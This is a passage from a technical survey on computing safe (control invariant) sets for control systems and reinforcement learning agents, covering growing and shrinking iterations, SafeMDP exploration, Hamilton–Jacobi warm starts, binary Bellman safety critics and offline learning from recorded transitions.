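In a linear system without disturbances, a state at the origin stays there under zero input. If the constraints allow this, the origin alone is a safe seed. After i passes, the growing set contains exactly the states the controller can bring to the origin within i steps without breaking a constraint.

Rungger and Tabuada give conditions under which the growing sets fill the largest safe set in the limit, except possibly for points on its boundary. There must be no disturbance, the system must be controllable (without constraints, the inputs could steer it from any state to any other), and K and the set of inputs must be polytopes with the origin in their interior. These conditions do not guarantee that shrinking stops, so growing is clearly the better choice in this common case.

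The reason is that the controller can keep a state slightly inside the kernel safe without using the full range of allowed inputs and positions. Take a kernel state r and scale it to λr, with λ slightly below 1. The controller can follow the safe path from r, scaled by λ, and use the remaining range to steer a small part of the state to zero. After a fixed number of steps, the state is a smaller multiple of some kernel state, which leaves more of the range unused. Repeating this finitely many times brings the state to the origin.

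The eight-state example lacks this property because no controller can gradually move a car from the circular track to the parking place. Disturbances also complicate matters. It is therefore important to know when the growing sets converge to the largest safe set, and how fast. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* addresses both questions and remarks that earlier work had studied them poorly.

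Linear systems even allow a kind of growth that doesn't start from a known safe set. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, start from any closed, bounded and convex set Ω with the origin in its interior, whether or not it is control invariant. They first ignore the limits on the state and consider the sets Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, where the controller can steer every state in Ω_k into Ω in k steps. They stop at the first N for which the convex hull of Ω₁ to Ω_N, the smallest convex set that contains them all, also contains Ω.

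This hull is control invariant. Any point in it is a weighted average of points from the sets Ω_k. If the controller averages the corresponding inputs with the same weights, the next state is an average of points one step closer to Ω, and the hull contains all such averages. Fiacchini and Alamir then scale the hull down until it fits inside K, or use a less conservative method that accounts for K from the start.

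Their stopping test may never succeed for a given Ω, so they rescale Ω to make it succeed. They also avoid computing the sets Ω_k explicitly, because a box in 20 dimensions has only 40 faces but about a million corners. They check a sufficient condition with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. For a system with 20 state variables and 10 inputs, the method found an approximation of the largest safe set in under two seconds.

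### Relaxations that make shrinking stop

Rungger and Tabuada offer two ways to stop shrinking after finitely many passes with a usable set. The first allows a small violation of the constraints. Let n be the number of state variables. Shrinking stops when another n passes would move the boundary by at most ε. The method then slightly enlarges the last few sets to include states from which the controller can correct the remaining error within n steps. The result contains the whole kernel and is control invariant if the state and input may exceed their limits by δ = cε. A linear program gives the constant c in advance, so an engineer can choose ε to match a tolerable violation. In the triangle example, c is 2, and δ is already 8/243, about 0.03, when the stopping test starts at pass 3.

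This suits soft limits, such as a comfortable temperature range, but it suits a hard limit, such as a wall, only if the engineer first moves the limit inwards by δ.

The second way keeps the original constraints but makes the one-step rule stricter. Each pass keeps a state only if some action takes it at least ρ inside the current set, whatever the disturbance. The process stops when a pass moves the boundary by at most ρ. The margin is then at least as large as the gap between the last two sets, so the last set is control invariant under the original rule.

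The proof cancels the margin ρ from both sides of an inclusion, which is valid for closed convex sets but can fail for sets with gaps. For example, widening the points −1 and 1 on a line by 1 gives the interval from −2 to 2. This contains the interval from −1 to 1, which is the point 0 widened by 1, but 0 is not in the original set. Rungger and Tabuada also apply the method to non-convex sets, so for a region with obstacles it is sensible to test S ⊆ F(S) directly on the result.

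For a class of nonlinear systems, *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) divides the region into boxes and overestimates where each box can go in one step. The method discards a box if no part of it can reach the current set, keeps it if a single input sends the whole box into the set, and otherwise splits it in two, until the pieces are narrower than a chosen width. With a margin like ρ, the process stops after finitely many passes and returns a control invariant set.

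*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) uses a similar scheme and discards any box that is still undecided at the smallest width. This cannot make the final set unsafe, because each remaining box still has an input that keeps its states inside the set. But it can discard safe boxes, which can lead to the removal of other boxes that depended on them. An empty answer therefore means only that the method found no invariant set at that resolution.

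### How mistakes spread

Suppose someone shrinking K in the eight-state example wrongly deletes states 1 and 4, which leaves {2,3,5,6,7}. The next pass removes state 2 because it needs 1, state 5 because it needs 4, and the doomed state 7. Only {3,6} remains, and the pass after that removes both, so the two wrong deletions lead to the loss of all five safe states.

Now suppose someone growing a set from {1} has reached {1,2} and wrongly adds state 7. The next pass correctly adds 3, but also adds 6, because the action at 6 leads to 7. The process stops at {1,2,3,6,7}, although a crash is certain from 6 and 7.

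| | Wrong removal while shrinking | Wrong addition while growing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent? | Yes, since no pass adds states | Yes, since no pass removes states |
| Which other states go wrong? | Safe states that depended on the removed one | Doomed states that lead to the added one |
| Type of error | Conservative | Permissive |
| Worst case | An empty set | A set that includes every doomed state that can reach the added one |

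The opposite mistakes do little harm if they are temporary. If a shrinking pass fails to remove 7, or a growing pass fails to add 3, a later pass can correct the mistake. A growing algorithm should therefore add a state only on strong evidence, since waiting only delays the addition. When a shrinking algorithm learns from data, it needs either strong evidence before it removes a state or some way to protect certain states from removal.

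Applying F alone, without the intersection or union, lets states enter and leave. In a finite system, an engineer can remove wrongly added states from a grown set by applying F enough times, provided the check doesn't reuse the incorrect information that let them in. For example, starting from {1,2,7}, F gives {1,2,3,6} and then {1,2,3}. This works because F is monotone: k applications to any set of allowed states give a subset of what k applications to K give, so every doomed state is gone by the time shrinking from K would have finished.

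Wrong deletions are harder to correct. Applying F repeatedly to {2,3,5,6,7} gives {3,4,6}, {3,5} and {4}, and then alternates between {3,5} and {4} forever. State 1 never returns, because its only support was itself. States 4 and 5 each return one pass after the other appears, then drop out on the next pass because the other is missing.

### SafeMDP: growing a set under uncertainty

A robot exploring unknown ground cannot start from K, because it does not know K. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) introduced SafeMDP for this case in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The system has finitely many states, and the agent knows where each action leads. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), and s is allowed if r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of r, but only at states it visits. It starts from a seed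 set of states it knows are allowed, and it can get from any of these states to any other without leaving the set.

The algorithm models r with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby states tend to have similar values. After some measurements, the process gives each state a mean estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is larger far from the measured states. The confidence interval for r(s) is

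μ(s) ± √β · σ(s),

where β sets the level of caution. The algorithm intersects each new interval with all earlier ones for the same state. The lower end l(s) can therefore only rise, and the set of states that the algorithm considers safe never shrinks.

A new state s has to meet three conditions before the agent may visit it:

- **Safe:** the current set contains a state s′ with l(s′) − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two states and L is a known limit on how fast r can change with distance.
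- **Reachable:** some action leads from the current set to s in one step.
- **Returnable:** some path leads from s back to the current set through states that meet the first condition.

The return set is based on the third condition. The second is new, and it matters because the agent has to travel to the states it measures. In the eight-state system, growing the set from {1} by calculation alone gives {1,2,3}, but an agent at state 1 can never leave, so SafeMDP would stay at {1}. If state 1 had a second action leading to 3, the agent could explore 3 and then 2, once the first condition held for both. It would never enter 4, even if it knew 4 was allowed, because no path leads back.

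The agent looks within its current set for candidate states, where a high measurement could prove a new state safe. It picks the candidate with the widest confidence interval, drives there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates all the intervals. It stops when no candidate's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

To say how much the agent will find, Turchetta and colleagues define an operator R_ε. It gives the states that meet all three conditions when the agent knows r on the current set only up to an error of ε, so the first condition becomes r(s′) − ε − L·d(s,s′) ≥ h. Let R̄_ε(S₀) be the set that results from applying this operator repeatedly to the seed S₀, and let R̄_0(S₀) be the same with ε = 0. Their theorem concerns the set Ŝ that the algorithm reaches after a finite number of measurements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state that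 is not allowed, and

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ ⊆ R̄_0(S₀).

Both bounds come from growing the seed, so neither is the viability kernel. Even the upper bound depends on L. If neighbouring states are one metre apart and L is 0.2 per metre, the agent can infer from one state that its neighbour is safe only if the first state's value is at least 0.2 above the threshold. If L is too large, the agent will therefore never identify some safe states, however many measurements it takes.

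The safety part of the proof is an induction over passes. The seed is safe, and if every interval contains the true value, the first condition admits only allowed states. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same induction for a more recent algorithm. The induction requires all the intervals to be correct at once, and the probability 1 − δ refers to this event. If the lower end of even one interval is too high, the algorithm could admit a state that is not allowed, and because it intersects intervals, later measurements could not lower that end.

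To make the intervals reliable, the theorem sets β_t = 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ) at measurement t, where B limits how irregular r can be and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about r. These values are very cautious. The theorem does not cover the experiments, because they use a fixed β = 2, which aims for safety at each step rather than over the whole run, and they use each new interval without intersecting it with earlier ones.

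The main experiment simulates a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a steep hill and a crater. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold corresponds to 25 degrees. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action. A version without the return condition soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. A third version met all the safety conditions but did not choose measurements to expand the safe set, and explored only a small part of the area.

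SafeMDP requires each action to have one known result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this kind of exploration to random outcomes, but lists restoring the return condition as future work.

### Safe regions that the seed cannot reach

Growth can miss a second safe region, either because the agent cannot get there without crossing disallowed states or because it lacks evidence that the region is safe.

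The evidence problem arises even when no travel is involved, as when an engineer tuning a controller can try any setting next. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for methods that use an ordinary Gaussian process. Far from all the measurements, the model's prediction returns to its initial assumptions, an estimate near zero with large uncertainty, so the probability it assigns to safety stays below the required level. In the paper's example, with ten measurements and a required confidence of about 97.7%, a setting cannot qualify as safe if it is more than 0.56 from every measured one. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away, so the method never tries it.

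The limit loosens as measurements accumulate. After about 80 measurements with the same noise and model, the formula would no longer rule out a point 0.7 away. But the formula gives a best case, and Li, Duennbier and colleagues found that the regions explored in practice are smaller. They add data from a related task, such as a simulation, where unsafe trials do no harm. A joint model of the two tasks can then give confident predictions about the second region before anyone tries it on the real system. This depends on how well the related task matches the real one.

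*GoSafe* (2021) instead relies on being able to interrupt a trial. It first grows a safe set in the usual way, while learning the states from which its backup controllers can keep the system safe. It then tries controller settings from anywhere in the parameter space, always starting from a known safe state, and can switch to a backup if the trial goes badly. If this global search started too early, many trials would be interrupted because few states would have a proven backup. Li, Duennbier and colleagues point out that the method also assumes the system approaches danger slowly enough for the backup to take over in time.

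Recent methods that learn the system's dynamics while controlling it still have this limit. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) guarantees discovery only of safe policies that the agent can reach without trying possibly unsafe ones. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar restriction, but notes that a smaller safety margin can merge regions that a larger one keeps separate.

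None of this removes the travel problem. If every route from the rover's seed to another plain crosses a cliff, simulation data may prove that the plain is safe, but this rover still can't drive there, so the plain would be useful only to a rover that lands on it.

### Starting from a guess

An engineer often has no seed and finds starting from K too slow, but has a plausible guess, such as a previously computed safe set or the output of a neural network. Starting from such a guess is called a warm start. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) analyses warm starts for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for continuous-time systems.

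This method gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest distance from failure the system will ever have if the controller acts optimally against the worst disturbance. States with a positive value are safe. The standard computation starts from l(x), the current distance from failure. At each step it replaces V(x) with the smaller of l(x) and the best value the controller can guarantee a moment later. This is a numerical form of shrinking from K. A warm start begins from a guess k(x) instead of l(x).

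Herbert and colleagues prove that the converged values never exceed the true ones, whatever the guess, so the final safe set contains no doomed state. They also prove that the computation converges exactly to the true values if the guess is nowhere below them. For sets, both results follow from monotonicity. The sets computed from a guess always lie inside those computed from the set of all states, and they always contain the kernel if the guess does.

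A guess that is too large is therefore harmless only once the iteration has converged. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) applies warm starts to candidate safety functions and notes that an invalid candidate becomes less unsafe with each iteration. Until convergence, however, the candidate is still unsafe, as with {1,2,3,4,5,6}.

The computation can get stuck if the initial guess is too small. In one example, Herbert and colleagues start with values that mark every state unsafe and slope in the wrong direction everywhere. The computation converges to a solution in which every state is still unsafe, which is a numerical form of the spurious fixed point. They had to look hard for such cases, and most of their guesses that were too low still led to the exact answer. One likely reason is that values carry more information than set membership. A state's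 negative value can still rise if the system can move from that state to one with a higher value. This would not help states 4 and 5, since each leads only to the other.

Sometimes we know in advance whether the old solution is too large or too small. If a drone picks up a package or the wind strengthens, the kernel can only shrink, so the old solution is too large and a warm start from it converges to the exact kernel. If the wind weakens, the old kernel may be too small, but it is still control invariant, because any action that kept the drone safe in the stronger wind also does so in the weaker one. The warm start then grows a known safe set and has a usable set at every step. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses this kind of update when new data change the estimated limits on the disturbance.

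A warm start does not always save time. When mass and wind increased in a quadcopter model with ten state variables, Herbert and colleagues needed 2.8 hours with a warm start and about 3.7 without. In a smaller example, a warm start took 112 steps instead of 311 when the disturbance grew, but 213 instead of 110 when it shrank.

*Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian et al., 2023) reduces the work further by updating only states near the boundary of the guessed set. Its algorithm, HJ-Patch, lowers the value of a boundary state if no action can keep the system from losing value there, then checks the state's neighbours, and continues until no boundary state needs a change. If it converges, the result is the largest control invariant subset of the guess. The proof covers only the points of a grid, so the system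 can still fail if the grid is coarse.

A test on a four-variable quadcopter paired a controller that always failed on its own with a filter based on a safety function learned by a neural network. With the filter, 66.1% of trajectories still became unsafe. Patching the learned function cut this to 4.4%, while a full Hamilton–Jacobi computation starting from the same function reached 2.0% with about 14 times the computation. In a two-variable cruise-control example with a fine grid, patching reduced failures from 51% to zero in 100 trials.

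HJ-Patch only lowers values, so it cannot add a safe state that the guess left out, and Tonkens and colleagues leave expansion to future work. Like a wrong removal, an omission can also cause other safe states to be removed. The guess {2,3,5,6} contains three safe states and one doomed one, but patching it gives the empty set because the guess lacks 1 and 4. Adding a certified seed to the guess before patching prevents an empty result. With {1} added, the result is {1,2,3}.

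Growing can also follow patching, since the patched set is control invariant and therefore a valid seed. From the guess {1,2,4,5,6}, patching removes 6 and growing then adds 3, which gives the whole kernel. This works because the guess contains both loops. If it contained only one, the result would leave out the states that depend on the other.

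## Training a safe-or-unsafe classifier on its own predictions

Most of the methods above need a model that gives the result of every action, but a reinforcement learning agent often has only a record of its actions, the states they led to and any failures. It can train a safety critic on this record, but the record rarely contains the right labels. A crash doesn't prove that the actions before it were unsafe, since a different choice later might have prevented it, and a finite run can't prove that failure will never happen. Engineers therefore label each action with the critic's prediction for the next state, a method called bootstrapping.

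### The binary Bellman equation

Castellano and colleagues study a critic b(s,a) with only two values. It should be 1 if failure is unavoidable once the system takes action a in state s, and 0 if later actions can still avoid failure forever. In their setting each action has one result, the list of actions is finite, and the only feedback is a signal i(s), which is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. The correct critic satisfies the binary Bellman equation

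b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min b(s′,a′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, and the minimum runs over all actions a′ at s′. In a failure state, the right-hand side is 1. In an allowed state, it is the value of the best action at s′. An action is therefore unsafe if the current state is a failure or the next state offers no safe action.

This is equivalent to F(S) = S. Let C be the set of states that have at least one action with value 0. An allowed state belongs to C exactly when at least one of its actions leads into C, so C = F(C). Conversely, every fixed point of F gives a critic that assigns 0 to each action leading from an allowed state into the set and 1 to every other action. The eight-state example therefore has four solutions, shown in the columns below with the safe set at the top of each.

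| Action | {1,2,3,4,5} | {1,2,3} | {3,4,5} | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 → 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 → 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 → 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 → 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe actions rated unsafe | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The correct critic is the least of the four, with the fewest 1s, and the critic for the empty set is the greatest.

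Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this choice because its update is a contraction, which means that each update multiplies the largest gap between any two critics by at most a fixed factor below 1. The update therefore has a single fixed point, and repeating it converges to that point from any starting critic. The factor usually comes from a discount γ on the next state's value. The binary equation doesn't discount the next value, so its update is not a contraction. For example, a critic that is 0 everywhere and a critic that is 1 everywhere still differ by 1 after an update, at every action in an allowed state.

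Other undiscounted problems behave the same way. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) describes a range of solutions between a least and a largest one for deterministic problems of minimising a total cost.

Neural networks add further solutions because their outputs can take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, state 1's value only has to equal itself, and the values of states 4 and 5 only have to equal each other, so there are infinitely many solutions.

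### A perfect training score for a useless critic

Suppose the network outputs 1 for every state and action. Every label is then also 1, either because the state is a failure or because the next state has the value 1. The predictions match the labels, so the training error is zero. Castellano and colleagues call this solution the spurious fixed point. A critic that reaches it has collapsed, and a filter based on that critic permits no action. The correct critic also has zero training error, so we can't use the error to tell the two apart.

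The training error can even rank critics in the wrong order. Suppose the correct critic in the table had a value of 1 instead of 0 for 2 → 1. It would be wrong about one action but would violate two equations, those for 2 → 1 and 3 → 2. The collapsed critic is wrong about six actions but violates no equations, so a developer who saves the version with the lowest training error would keep the collapsed one.

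Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found a similar weakness in ordinary value functions. They studied the Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This error was only weakly related to the distance from the true values, because mistakes on the two sides can cancel. They also proved that with finite data, infinitely many wrong functions can satisfy the equation exactly. Complete data would leave only one solution in their setting, but still leave several for a safety critic.

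The exact equation permits only conservative errors, but missing data can cause a more dangerous one, where the critic rates an unsafe transition safe. If the record in the example lacks the transition 7 → 8, a critic can rate both 6 → 7 and 7 → 8 safe and still satisfy every recorded equation.

A developer can detect a complete collapse by counting the actions that the critic rates safe. A partial collapse is harder to notice. The critic for {1,2,3} rates three actions safe and has zero error, so a developer can't tell from the training score that the circular track is missing from its safe set.

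### What the other solutions guarantee

Castellano and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, for every solution except the spurious one, the safe set C is control invariant and the system cannot enter it from outside. Both properties follow from C = F(C). As part of the same theorem, they prove that the system stays in C under any policy that avoids actions with value 1 there, even one that picks at random among the remaining actions.

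This last part holds because the right-hand side of the equation equals the larger of i(s) and min b(s′,a′). For a state in C and an action with value 0, both terms must be 0. The state is therefore not a failure, and s′ has an action with value 0, which puts s′ in C. The same argument applies at s′ and every later state, so the system stays in C as long as the policy uses only actions with value 0.

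The ban on entry from outside does not apply to failure states, because their actions have value 1 wherever they lead. For example, a car that bounced off the wall into the parking place would enter C from outside without breaking the ban. This exception doesn't matter when a failure ends the episode.

Castellano and colleagues call C maximal because of a corollary. If part of a safe set is reachable from the rest of the set, that part cannot be the safe set of any solution. In the example, the corollary rules out {1,2}, because the car can reach it from 3, but not {1,2,3}, because the car cannot reach it from 4 or 5. A critic can therefore satisfy the theorem and still classify circling as unsafe.

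### Tables that start with every action safe

This theorem introduced the explicit fixed-point account of binary safety critics and grew out of two earlier papers by the same four researchers. In one of them, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues gave each action a number instead of a yes-or-no label. The number is the smallest limit on damage that an agent can be certain of never exceeding. They noted that the equation for these numbers has many fixed points, since adding the same whole number to every entry of one fixed point gives another. They proved that iteration from zero reaches the smallest fixed point, which gives the true limits.

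The other paper, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), introduced a method called Barrier-Learner. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action, and at the start it presumes every pair safe. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick at random a pair that the table still rates safe, and try it once.
2. Mark the pair unsafe if damage occurs, or if the table rates every action at the next state unsafe.

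A mark is permanent. The expected number of trials before the table is correct is at most

(L + 1) · (n/ρ) · log(n + 1),

where n is the number of pairs, ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can reveal its damage. The bound assumes that the learner can try any pair at will, so it suits a simulator better than a real robot.

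This method also bootstraps, since the second test in step 2 uses the table's own entries, but it cannot collapse. Every mark traces back to damage the learner observed, so the method never marks a safe pair.

Tables become large quickly. The paper's simulated robot has two position variables and a heading, and moves in a square room with an obstacle. Even a coarse grid gives 28,224 pairs, and the experiment ran for two million episodes. A neural network generalises, so it can handle continuous states and learn from fewer examples, but the guarantee no longer holds. When training raises the output at a doomed state, it may also raise the outputs at similar safe states, even though no damage occurred there.

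Bootstrapping can make such an error permanent. Suppose training on the doomed state 6 also raises the output at state 4, because the car moves fast in both. The label for 5 → 4 becomes 1, the network learns it, and the label for 4 → 5 then becomes 1 too. After that, the wrong output at each state keeps the other's label wrong, and no recorded transition contradicts either label.

### Anchoring the network with known safe actions

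The algorithm in the 2024 paper therefore adds a set of actions that the engineer already knows to be safe. They can come from states near an equilibrium or from the runs of a trusted policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit the network to the known safe actions, with label 0.
2. Run several episodes, choosing at random among the actions with outputs below 1/2, and store the transitions.
3. Compute a label for every stored transition from the right-hand side of the equation, using the network's current outputs. Collect the transitions with labels of at least 1/2 in an unsafe set.
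4. Train the network on the known safe actions and the unsafe set until it classifies all of them correctly.
5. Recompute the labels, because the network has changed. If it gets any of them wrong, go back to step 4. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 3 leaves stored transitions with labels below 1/2 out of the training set, so all the safe examples in that set come from step 1. Without those examples, the set would contain only unsafe ones, and a network that outputs 1 everywhere would fit it perfectly. Including them means that such a network misclassifies the known safe actions and cannot pass step 4.

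Castellano and colleagues report observing this protection empirically, but they do not prove that the loop ends or which solution it reaches if it does. In the eight-state example, a known safe action at state 1 rules out a total collapse, but both {1,2,3} and the kernel remain possible solutions.

*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves a related result for goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. Without a discount, the Bellman equation for such goals can have several solutions. The correct solution is the only one if the value is zero in every closed group of states where the system can never meet the goal. Similarly, one anchor is not enough for the safety critic. In the example, the kernel is the only solution once each of the two loops has a known safe action.

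The check in steps 4 and 5 is also weaker than the full equation. Suppose the only known safe action is 1 → 1 and the network rates everything else unsafe. The label for 2 → 1 is 0, so step 3 leaves this transition out, and the network passes the check although its safe set {1} is not a fixed point of F. The check does enforce that every recorded action rated safe starts in an allowed state and leads to a state with an action rated safe. On the recorded transitions, this is the inclusion S ⊆ F(S), which safety requires. The check does not push the set to grow, so the set's size depends on how far the network generalises from the known safe actions.

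The method also needs failure examples. The signal i(s) refers to the state where a transition starts. If an episode ends on contact with the wall and the program never stores the wall state as the start of a transition, nothing forces any label to be 1, and a critic that rates everything safe satisfies the recorded equations.

### The pendulum experiment

Castellano and colleagues tested the algorithm on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor balances it. The state consists of the rod's angle and angular velocity, and the motor can apply five evenly spaced torques. The rod fails when it reaches the horizontal. The known safe data was a small grid of states and actions near the upright position. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and they retrained the network every ten episodes.

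The comparison method is a critic, trained with a discount factor of 0.9999, that estimates the smallest future distance from failure. An action counts as safe if the estimate is at least a threshold η. In principle η can be zero, and with a higher value fewer actions count as safe. Both methods use networks with two hidden layers of 256 units.

Over five random seeds, the binary critic had fewer failures during training. Its safety rate after training (the share of episodes without a failure) was perfect according to the paper's text, but "almost perfect" according to the caption of the results figure. The discounted critic reached 100% only with high thresholds.

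The thresholds reduced freedom of action, which the paper measures by the entropy of each policy's choice of action, averaged over safe states that the pendulum can reach from upright. With five actions, the entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same one and about 1.61 if it takes all five equally often. Each policy picked uniformly among the actions its critic rated safe, so lower entropy means that fewer actions were rated safe. At the thresholds where the discounted critic was fully safe, its policy had lower entropy than the binary critic's policy. The binary critic therefore balanced safety and freedom of action better, without a threshold to tune.

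The experiment shows that a network can learn a useful safe set from the undiscounted equation. Because the system had only two state variables, Castellano and colleagues could compute the true safe region numerically, and they report that the learned set lay inside it. Unlike the training score, such a comparison reveals both permissive and conservative errors.

The evidence that the method is safer than discounting is less clear. The two methods used different exploration rules during training, which may account for part of the difference in failures. The discount was also mild, with an event 200 steps ahead keeping about 98% of its weight, so some of the baseline's mistakes may come from network error rather than from discounting. The training episodes also started from states inside the true safe region, whereas an engineer trying to find that region would have to start from a smaller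 set.

The pendulum also doesn't test the hardest cases. It can probably return to upright from almost every state in which it can avoid falling, so safe data near upright are enough, and it has nothing like the separate loop 4–5. Each action has only one result, so one trial shows where it leads, whereas an action with random outcomes can succeed many times before it fails. A robot with dozens of state variables would also never visit most of its state space, where the critic's ratings would depend entirely on generalisation.

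### Later critics

The publications page of Agustin Castellano, the first author, lists three papers from 2025 and 2026. Their titles are about energy storage, faster predictive control and learning from expert demonstrations, and none mentions the binary critic.

Other papers still use a discount. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) notes that its undiscounted safety equations are generally not contractions, and adds a discount. *FAITH* (2026) does the same and describes its critic as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. *FAITH* also trains a second network, a backup actor, which chooses the action at the next state when a label is computed. Such an actor can replace the minimum over actions when there are too many actions to list. But if it misses the best action, the label is too high, and bootstrapping passes this conservative error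 back to earlier states.

Wang and Zhang keep binary labels without a discount, but they compute each round's labels from a frozen copy of the previous round's safe set, so the labels do not change while the network trains on them.

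## Learning from recorded data by repeated removal

In the offline setting, a learner gets a fixed set of recorded transitions. The recordings might come from human drivers, an old controller or random steering. Each entry contains a state, an action, the next state and any violation. Training doesn't require crashing a robot, but the learner cannot test actions that are missing from the recordings.

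This can make the labels of the binary Bellman equation wrong. Each label uses the lowest value among all actions at the next state, including actions never taken there in the data. The network's outputs for those actions are guesses, and the minimum selects the lowest one, so a single output that is wrongly low can make a doomed state look safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and presents FISOR, an offline method that approximates the minimum over recorded actions only.

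Wang and Zhang's method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), shrinks the allowed set K round by round without needing a minimum over actions. Each round keeps a state if enough of the recorded transitions from it lead to states kept in the previous round.

### One round of removal

The method starts with K̂₀ = K. Round k then works as follows:

1. Freeze the previous set K̂ₖ₋₁. Label a recorded transition 1 if it involves no violation and its next state belongs to K̂ₖ₋₁, and 0 otherwise.
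2. Train a network to predict this label from the starting state alone. Weight the positive examples by τ and the negative ones by 1 − τ. The experiments use τ = 0.995, so a positive example counts 199 times as much as a negative one.
3. Convert the network's output into an estimate p̂ₖ(s) of the probability that a recorded transition from state s has label 1.
4. Remove every state whose estimate is below a threshold p_min, which is 0.1 in the main experiments.
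5. Keep a recorded state regardless of its estimate if its own recording continues for at least k transitions without a violation.

The weighting reflects the fact that one good action is enough to make a state safe. Positive examples can therefore be rare at a safe state, and an unweighted network might ignore them. If a fraction p of the transitions from a state are positive, a perfectly trained network outputs

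τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)).

With τ = 0.995, the output is about 0.96 when 10% of the transitions are positive, and 0.5 when only 0.5% are. Step 3, the calibration, reverses this distortion by subtracting the log-odds of τ from the log-odds of the output, then adding a small correction fitted on trajectories that the network did not train on. With a perfect network, τ would have no effect on which states remain. It only gives rare positives more weight during training.

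Step 5 protects states from removal because a wrong removal is permanent and can cause other safe states to be removed too. If outcomes are not random, a car's 20 transitions without a violation prove that its starting state belongs in the set for the first 20 rounds, whatever the network predicts. Step 5 protects the state only for those rounds. In the eight-state example, a recorded transition from 6 to 7 protects state 6 in round 1 but not in round 2, when it should be removed. Protected states also count as survivors when the next round's labels are computed, which helps keep the states that lead to them in the set.

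The method decides when to stop by tracking the fraction of a separate group of validation states that have passed every round so far. In the car test described below, it stops when this fraction varies by at most 0.005 over a window of eight rounds, in five consecutive checks. A steady fraction does not prove that the removal is complete, because removing a long, thin region of doomed states could eliminate just 0.07% of the validation states per round, which would still meet the stopping criterion.

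### What the two theorems guarantee

Wang and Zhang prove that the exact sets Kₖ shrink to the viability kernel under the compactness conditions given earlier. Computing these sets requires full knowledge of the system.

Their recovery theorem covers the learned sets, under the same conditions and with one known result per action. It considers any set C of allowed states that the recorded behaviour supports. From every state in C, that behaviour must have a probability of at least α of making a transition that stays in C without a violation. The theorem also assumes that the estimate p̂ₖ(s) is never more than ε₊ too high or ε₋ too low. If

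ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then C ⊆ K̂ₖ ⊆ Kₖ in every round. The states that survive all rounds therefore include all of C and no doomed states.

Suppose α is 0.2 and both errors are at most 0.05. The threshold must then be above 0.05 and at most 0.15, so 0.1 works. A state in C has a true probability of at least 0.2, so its estimate is at least 0.15 and it stays. A state that should be removed has a true probability of zero, because none of its actions leads into the previous set. Its estimate is at most 0.05, so the method removes it. The method may keep or remove a state with a true probability of 0.08, but keeping it does no harm in that round, since at least one of its actions leads into the previous set. If both errors could reach 0.1, no threshold would work, because α has to exceed their sum.

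The assumption about errors must hold in every round and at every state still in the set, including states far from any recording, whereas a test on held-out data measures only average accuracy. A large dataset may not guarantee a small error bound either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in large state spaces, good coverage and a class of functions that contains the right answer do not guarantee efficient learning from recordings, although that result is about maximising reward.

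### Safe states that the recordings do not support

The set C can be much smaller than the viability kernel. Suppose state 2 in the eight-state example had a second action, failing to brake, which led to state 6. State 2 would still be safe, because braking leads to the parking place. But if the recorded drivers braked there only 5% of the time, the method would remove it. For two rounds, nearly all the other transitions from state 2 also count as positive, because state 6 is still in the set. Round 2 removes state 6, so in round 3 only 5% of the labels at state 2 are positive, which is below the threshold of 0.1.

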